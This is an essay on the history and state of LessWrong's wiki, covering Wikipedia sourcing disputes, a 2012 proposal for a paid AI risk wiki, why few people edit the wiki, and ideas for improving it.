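Two users, Jo and Noah (2025), announced in *Mech interp wiki page and why you should edit Wikipedia* that they had written Wikipedia's first article on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. They saw Wikipedia as a place where journalists, policy staff and students look first, so they thought writing articles was an easy way to build up the field. They also thought it looked bad if the only pages a researcher could show an outsider were on LessWrong or arXiv, where researchers post papers that often haven't been peer reviewed.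 They suggested that an afternoon of editing might have a surprisingly large effect.

Others in the discussion added that language models learn from Wikipedia and often cite it when they search the web. One person noted that OpenAI's training data for GPT-3 included Wikipedia about 3.4 times over. The new article appeared in Google's results only after a Wikipedia reviewer approved it, and then became a top result within days.

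The main worry was losing control over what readers find. One commenter argued that most people and institutions without a Wikipedia article should not want one. Anyone who searches for the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda finds his own website, where he decides what to say. If he had a Wikipedia article, they would find whatever its most active editors had chosen, perhaps including a journalist's poor description from years ago. The same commenter thought Wikipedia was a good place for uncontroversial subjects that confuse newcomers, such as mechanistic interpretability.

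A co-author of the article replied that the gain in credibility might be worth the loss of control, and that a standard article on any topic should include honest criticism. This is a good answer for an article about a research field, but less convincing for one about a living person, who may have much more to lose if the article is bad.

A researcher in agent foundations, which studies the theory of rational agents, objected instead that too few people meant the same thing by the term for an accurate article to be possible, and that whoever wrote one would only be giving their own opinion. LessWrong's wiki has an advantage here because its editors can describe an unsettled idea before anyone has published an overview of it, and can use lenses to set out rival versions.

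A user called gjm warned that a group of enthusiastic LessWrong users could easily break Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest (COI) rules, or appear to, and make the articles worse. A similar concern soon came up on the article's talk page, in a discussion headed "Bad sourcing, COI editing". David Gerard, a veteran Wikipedia editor who has also been active on RationalWiki and used to comment on LessWrong, joined the discussion and referred to the forum post.

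TracingWoodgrains (2024), in *Reliable Sources*, quotes Gerard as writing that if something is not in a source Wikipedia considers reliable, "then the real world didn't care". By that standard, an article about a research field should wait until independent writers have described the field. An early version of Wikipedia's article *Mechanistic interpretability* instead opened with references to AI laboratories' web pages and arXiv papers.

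His critics think he applies the rules too harshly and bears a grudge. *Reliable Sources* describes him removing citations of the Free Beacon, a conservative news site, from dozens of articles in a few minutes, with little regard for what each citation supported. TracingWoodgrains, who wrote the essay, admits to not being a disinterested observer. In the 2025 discussion, one commenter cited the essay as evidence of a "smear campaign" against LessWrong.

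Gerard's objections here need an answer even if he has a grudge. Jo and Noah had openly recommended writing articles to build up their own field, which is close to what the conflict-of-interest rules are meant to discourage. The sourcing objection is more debatable. Aryaman, who had written most of the article by then, complained that other editors were removing material for citing arXiv papers, even ones that researchers in the field cited heavily. A rule against such papers protects readers from untested claims, but it also excludes much of the important work in a field where researchers often post results on arXiv first. Aryaman would now rather write something separate than get drawn into the dispute. LessWrong's wiki is an obvious alternative for someone in that position, though it would bring fewer readers and less credibility with outsiders.

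### Who cites the wiki, and for what

People outside the forum cite the wiki, but nobody seems to have counted how often. The known uses fall into a few groups, some safer than others.

Some writers cite the wiki for facts about LessWrong. Wikipedia's article on LessWrong cites the wiki's history page for the forum's move to new software, and the old wiki's FAQ for how LessWrong grew out of an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias. These are routine facts for which the site is a good source.

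Others use the wiki to explain the community's vocabulary. RationalWiki's basilisk article has seven references to LessWrong wiki pages, including "Shut up and multiply", a slogan about trusting calculations over intuitions, and "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle about tiny chances of enormous outcomes. Although RationalWiki's editors are unfriendly to LessWrong, they treated its wiki as the authority on what its users mean. The wiki's founders intended it for this purpose in 2009, and a glossary written by the people who use the words is a sensible source for their meaning.

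The anthropologist Beth Singler listed the wiki's basilisk page among her references in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), which analysed the thought experiment as a form of implicit religion. She also listed a Reddit thread and an entry from Know Your Meme, a site about internet jokes. Even a biased page can be useful evidence for research on how a community talks about an idea.

Technical work cites Arbital more often. "Embedded Agency" (2019), a paper by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant about agents that are part of the world they reason about, cites at least six Arbital pages, and a 2025 paper on power-seeking AI cites another. Citing one of these essay-like articles credits the person who developed the idea, but does not show that the idea is right or that anyone reviewed it. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, lists the wiki's page on the debate between Yudkowsky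 and Robin Hanson. The page is a convenient way to direct readers to a long exchange.

Anyone who cites the wiki should record which version they read. The basilisk page has changed address since Singler cited it on the old wiki. The Arbital pages have moved too, and in February 2025 the LessWrong team still needed Yudkowsky's approval before it could redirect the old links. The text can change as well. Wikipedia's reference dates the basilisk page to October 2015, when LessWrong first put it up, but links to a copy from March 2022. A dated copy of the page is usually enough for a definition, but for a claim about how AI systems behave, it is better to cite the paper or post the page relies on.

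## Why do so few people edit it, and what has the team said it will do?

In May 2012 Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) proposed a different kind of wiki, whose writers would be paid. *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* followed the model of Scholarpedia, an open-access encyclopedia written by chosen experts. The institute would select the authors, and its researchers would edit the articles at first. Muehlhauser listed about 110 example articles, from "Decision Theory" to "AI Arms Races".

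Most of the proposed wiki articles would contain research that nobody had published, even in a blog post. Muehlhauser wrote that much of the thinking about AI risk existed only in the heads and private documents of a few people. Anyone who wanted a clear picture had to read hundreds of articles and posts, then spend dozens of hours talking to the experts. He thought journal papers couldn't solve this, because even a 65-page paper by the philosopher David Chalmers could answer only a tiny fraction of the objections readers would find obvious. On a wiki, readers could go straight to the step in the argument they doubted.

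He put the cost at $462,000 over two years, or a little over $4,000 an article. The budget was $384,000 for remote researchers and writers, $48,000 for staff time, and $30,000 for the site itself. The staff time came to 1,920 hours, which the proposal described as 80 hours a week for 24 months. A commenter pointed out that it should have said 80 hours a month, since 80 a week would be more than 8,000 hours. Another commenter thought $30,000 was far too much for setting up free software. Someone replied that the real work was keeping a community going, and that even a gaming clan's website with 100 members often needs three or four administrators, each working five hours a week.

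One person warned that the internet was "littered with abandoned wikis" and asked why anyone would spend an hour revising an article after the first burst of enthusiasm. Someone else thought paying editors would prevent this. Muehlhauser agreed: "I have no hope of doing this entirely with volunteers." He already had six to eight productive volunteers, but far fewer than one in five of the people who offered to help turned out to be useful.

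The person who ran a private wiki at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, was more doubtful. They said that wiki hadn't been a great success, and that a public one would be embarrassing if nobody kept it up to date. They thought a dozen well-maintained pages summarising the core arguments, with links to more advanced material, would be enough.

### What the institute did instead

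Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, suggested that the institute instead spend the money on writing up its unpublished ideas as posts or papers, adding the missing topics to the existing LessWrong wiki, and trying to turn AI risk into a proper academic discipline. He worried that it would otherwise use up its energy writing down the basics and never get to anything new. Muehlhauser replied that all three were in the works, and he soon had three people improving the wiki.

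*AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (November 2012) reported the results. It credited 11 people, including Stuart Armstrong, Joshua Fox and Alex Altair, with creating or greatly expanding a set of articles on AI risk. The project's manager had put content ahead of style, so some of the grammar still needed work. The hope was that LessWrong's users would take over now that most of the work was done.

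A few people did contribute. One commenter listed 12 more articles that the wiki needed. According to notes added to the list later, the user AlexMennen wrote seven of them and another user wrote one. The other four have no such note.

The institute had described these improvements as preparation for the scholarly wiki, which was never built. Years later, a commenter on the original proposal asked why, and added that the LessWrong wiki seemed to be dead. Ruby also called it dead in about 2020, in a LessWrong post asking for help, titled "The Wiki is Dead, Long Live the Wiki!"

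The episode supports Muehlhauser's view of volunteers. The wiki grew quickly when an organisation chose the topics, put someone in charge and assigned writers, probably paying at least some of them. After that, growth depended on whether someone like AlexMennen happened to be interested.

### Missing tools and missing colleagues

In August 2023 a user asked the forum which features would make people edit the wiki much more, and offered to pay developers to build them. The question grew out of a suggestion by Vladimir Nesov, a long-time contributor. He thought the wiki lacked so many standard editing features that protecting a page from bad changes was too inconvenient to be practical. If people couldn't protect their work, they had less reason to put effort into it.

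One participant wanted a quick way to undo another editor's entire change. This would also discourage sweeping rewrites, because editors would know that others could reverse their work in much less time than it took to write. Others asked for standard wiki features, such as links made by typing double square brackets and an automatic list of the pages that link to the current one.

Several people thought the bigger problem was that readers didn't see the wiki at all. Its menu entry was called "Concepts" and led to a long, intimidating list, which left out pages imported from the old wiki as wiki-only pages. A "Read more" button cut off longer explanations, which suggested that nobody was expected to read them. For reasons like these, one user hardly ever read the text of tag pages and looked for a highly rated post instead.

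Other replies had little to do with features. One person couldn't see the wiki's purpose and wondered whether any topic important enough for a good page should have that page on Wikipedia instead. Someone answered that Wikipedia would never accept the sources needed for a page on, say, the LessWrong consensus about forecasting AI. Another problem raised in the exchange was that LessWrong had no agreed way to determine its consensus.

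Another contributor described the main obstacle as "social rather than technical". They had created a page soon after the new wiki opened, and at least one of the site's developers disliked it. The discussion that followed left the contributor feeling unwelcome and worried that further work would lead to long debates or be removed. A second participant reported a similar but milder experience.

Someone who had created a number of pages called the work a slog that nobody else helped with. When another participant suggested karma or thank-you pages for editors, the page creator replied, "I don't want thanks, I want colleagues."

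These were a few people who cared enough about the wiki to reply, so they can't speak for the many users who have never thought of editing it. Developers can fix some of their complaints by adding an undo button, better links and a more prominent menu entry. The rest depend on someone deciding what the wiki is for, and on staff and other users being friendlier to new editors.

The social causes seem more important. The old wiki declined even though it ran on MediaWiki, which has long had quick reverts, double-bracket links and a list of recent changes. Some of the features people requested in 2023 already existed. One participant asked for recent wiki edits to appear on the page that lists all posts, and for editors to get karma, but the team had announced both about two years earlier. Either the features weren't visible enough or they hadn't made much difference.

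The two kinds of cause partly overlap. For example, a good list of recent changes is a software feature that also lets editors see that other people are working alongside them.

### Karma for edits

In about 2021, the team introduced karma for wiki edits. Users could vote on each change, and the votes counted towards the editor's score. Each page listed its contributors in order of the karma they had earned there, and readers could hover over a name to see which passages that person had written. The team hoped this would encourage people to write lasting reference material and help readers decide which pages were worth their time. Early reactions were positive, and one user went through two months of edits and voted on them.

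The team replaced these votes with likes on whole pages in February 2025. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* doesn't explain what had gone wrong with them. Perhaps very few people look at individual edits, so most editors received very few votes.

The replacement may have made the motivation problem worse. Likes help readers choose a page but don't affect anyone's karma. Users can earn karma by writing a post on a subject, but apparently not by improving the wiki's page on it.

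### Personal pages and shared pages

Oliver Habryka has also considered giving writers more control over their pages. In a 2024 exchange with Gwern Branwen, published on Gwern's website as *Proposal*, he wrote that he wanted LessWrong to have more writing like Gwern's, which people can cite as a stable reference because its author keeps updating it. The site had never let users create personal wiki pages, mainly because readers would have no good way to find them. Habryka thought importing Arbital, then only an idea, might be a natural time to try them.

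Gwern was wary of wikis where everyone can have their own version of an article. People often start one because they are tired of Wikipedia's need for consensus, but he knew of none that had really succeeded. There are usually so few active editors that splitting them among several versions leaves every version poor, and the editors soon abandon them. The wikis that do well tend to have one version of each page and a small group of enthusiasts who write most of the content. But he also saw why LessWrong's users might not want to work that way. They mostly write for personal reasons, and writing an anonymous summary of what everyone thinks is not very rewarding.

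He proposed putting both on one page, with an ordinary article that anyone could edit at the top. Below it, each user could add an entry that only they could change, to criticise the article, collect links or make a brief point. Someone could start with one remark and gradually add to it, without having to write an introduction or a conclusion. Gwern hoped that people would then notice gaps in the shared article and fix those too. One person who liked the plan had added some unusual views on decision theory to the main wiki, and other editors had understandably removed them.

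Habryka's main concern was what he called the ontology problem. Shared wikis do well when everyone agrees on how to divide up the subject. A video game's programmers have already divided it into levels, enemies and attacks, so its wiki can have a page for each. People who think about alignment often divide it up differently from one another, and part of the appeal of a personal wiki is that the writer can choose the concepts.

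Gwern replied that a personal entry wouldn't need a shared article above it. For example, the researcher Alex Turner could write an entry called "Reward is not the optimization target" to organise his own posts on that idea. If other people started using the phrase, someone could copy his entry into a new shared article.

The lenses that the team added in 2025 put part of this into practice by letting people write a rival version of a page instead of fighting over the existing one. But a lens takes more work than one of Gwern's personal entries, because it is a separate page and a personal entry could be a single paragraph. His warning about spreading a few editors too thinly also applies to lenses, and Arbital, where LessWrong's lenses come from, was one of his examples of failure.

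Disputes over edits are also mostly a problem for busy wikis. The participant who explained lenses under the February 2025 announcement wrote in a footnote that a wiki has to solve another problem first: "does anyone care about this wiki?"

### What success would take

In July 2025, Habryka argued in skunnavakkam's thread that wikis reliably succeed in only a few areas, such as video games. Said Achmiz disagreed and listed wikis on other subjects, including guns in films, genealogy, hitchhiking, knitting and proteins. Habryka replied that he had meant standard references for a field, and that some of the wikis on the list were basically dead. One of them, Scholarpedia, which was the model for Muehlhauser's 2012 proposal, had published one article so far in 2025.

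He still thought that someone could improve the LessWrong wiki enough to make it the default reference on alignment. Most of the work would go into improving the pages and promoting them. Wiki pages are hard to promote because they may improve slowly over years without ever being news, whereas a post gets attention when it is published. He thought that trying to rank higher in search engines was mostly futile, though he also thought the wiki provided most of its value through search.

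He was giving his opinion of what the job would involve, and he did not offer to do it. Later in the thread he wrote that the wiki had a number of problems and had "not been our priority for quite a while".

Lightcone Infrastructure announced no plans for the wiki in its December 2025 fundraising post. It said its three biggest coding projects on LessWrong that year were rebuilding much of the site's code, which took about eight months of staff time, improving the tools for moderators, and adding a personalised feed to the front page. Moderation took up much of the remaining effort, partly because of a flood of AI-generated submissions. If it raised enough money, the projects it was most likely to take on in 2026 were language-model tools for LessWrong, systems for giving out grants, and communicating with the public about AI risk.

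Of these, the grantmaking work has clearly gone ahead. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* reports that by November 2026 the organisation was running a platform that helps donors share the cost of projects and had completed its first round of grants.

Money is probably part of the explanation. Muehlhauser's wiki would have cost $231,000 a year at 2012 prices, and Lightcone estimated that LessWrong already cost more than $1 million a year to run. Lightcone had less than a month's money in the bank when it published the fundraising post.

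### Language models and other ideas

Language models could greatly reduce the work. In the 2023 discussion, one user suggested giving GPT-4 each wiki page and the posts attached to it, and asking for one sentence on what each post added. The user guessed that doing this for every post on the site would cost about $5,000. Editors would then have a list of what was missing from each page, which a page like *Interpretability* needs.

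The team's own experiments have mostly involved posts. In late 2024 it launched a glossary tool that uses a language model to pick out difficult terms in a post and draft explanations for the author to approve. The original wiki had a similar purpose, but the tool attaches each explanation to a single post instead of a shared page. In 2026 the team released a new editor that lets AI agents work on drafts of posts, and required authors to label text written by a language model. The editor's automatic online saving did not cover tag pages. The clearest known example of a language model being used on the wiki itself is still the *AI Evaluations* page, which GPT-4 drafted in 2023.

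Someone on the EA Forum has gone further and made an experimental wiki about the long-term future, written entirely by language models. Its creator warns that any percentage or grade without a citation may be the model's guess.

Users have suggested many other changes. In *Improving the LessWrong Wiki*, Nathan Young put his wish list on a wiki page, admitted that he was deliberately misusing the wiki, and invited anyone who disagreed to edit the page. The table compares some of these suggestions with the team's plans.

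| Idea or plan | Who raised it, and when | The team's position |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect old Arbital links to LessWrong | LessWrong team, February 2025 | "hopefully within a few weeks", after Yudkowsky's approval |
| An easy-to-find list of recent changes | A user, February 2025 | No answer under the announcement |
| A list of the articles each user has worked on | A user, February 2025 | An obvious thing to want, but not available |
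| Let ordinary users sort pages into categories | A user, February 2025 | May need more thought |
| Comments in the margin, with disputed changes beside the text | Young, by November 2025 | None known |
| Language-model tools for LessWrong | Lightcone, December 2025 | Likely if funding allowed; no mention of the wiki |

The team gave a rough date only for the redirects, and even then said it had no fixed timeline. It has not published a dated plan for improving the articles or recruiting more editors. The user who asked for a list of recent changes had told the team that if it wanted a community of editors, the list "will be their home". A team member replied to that user's other two suggestions but not to this one.
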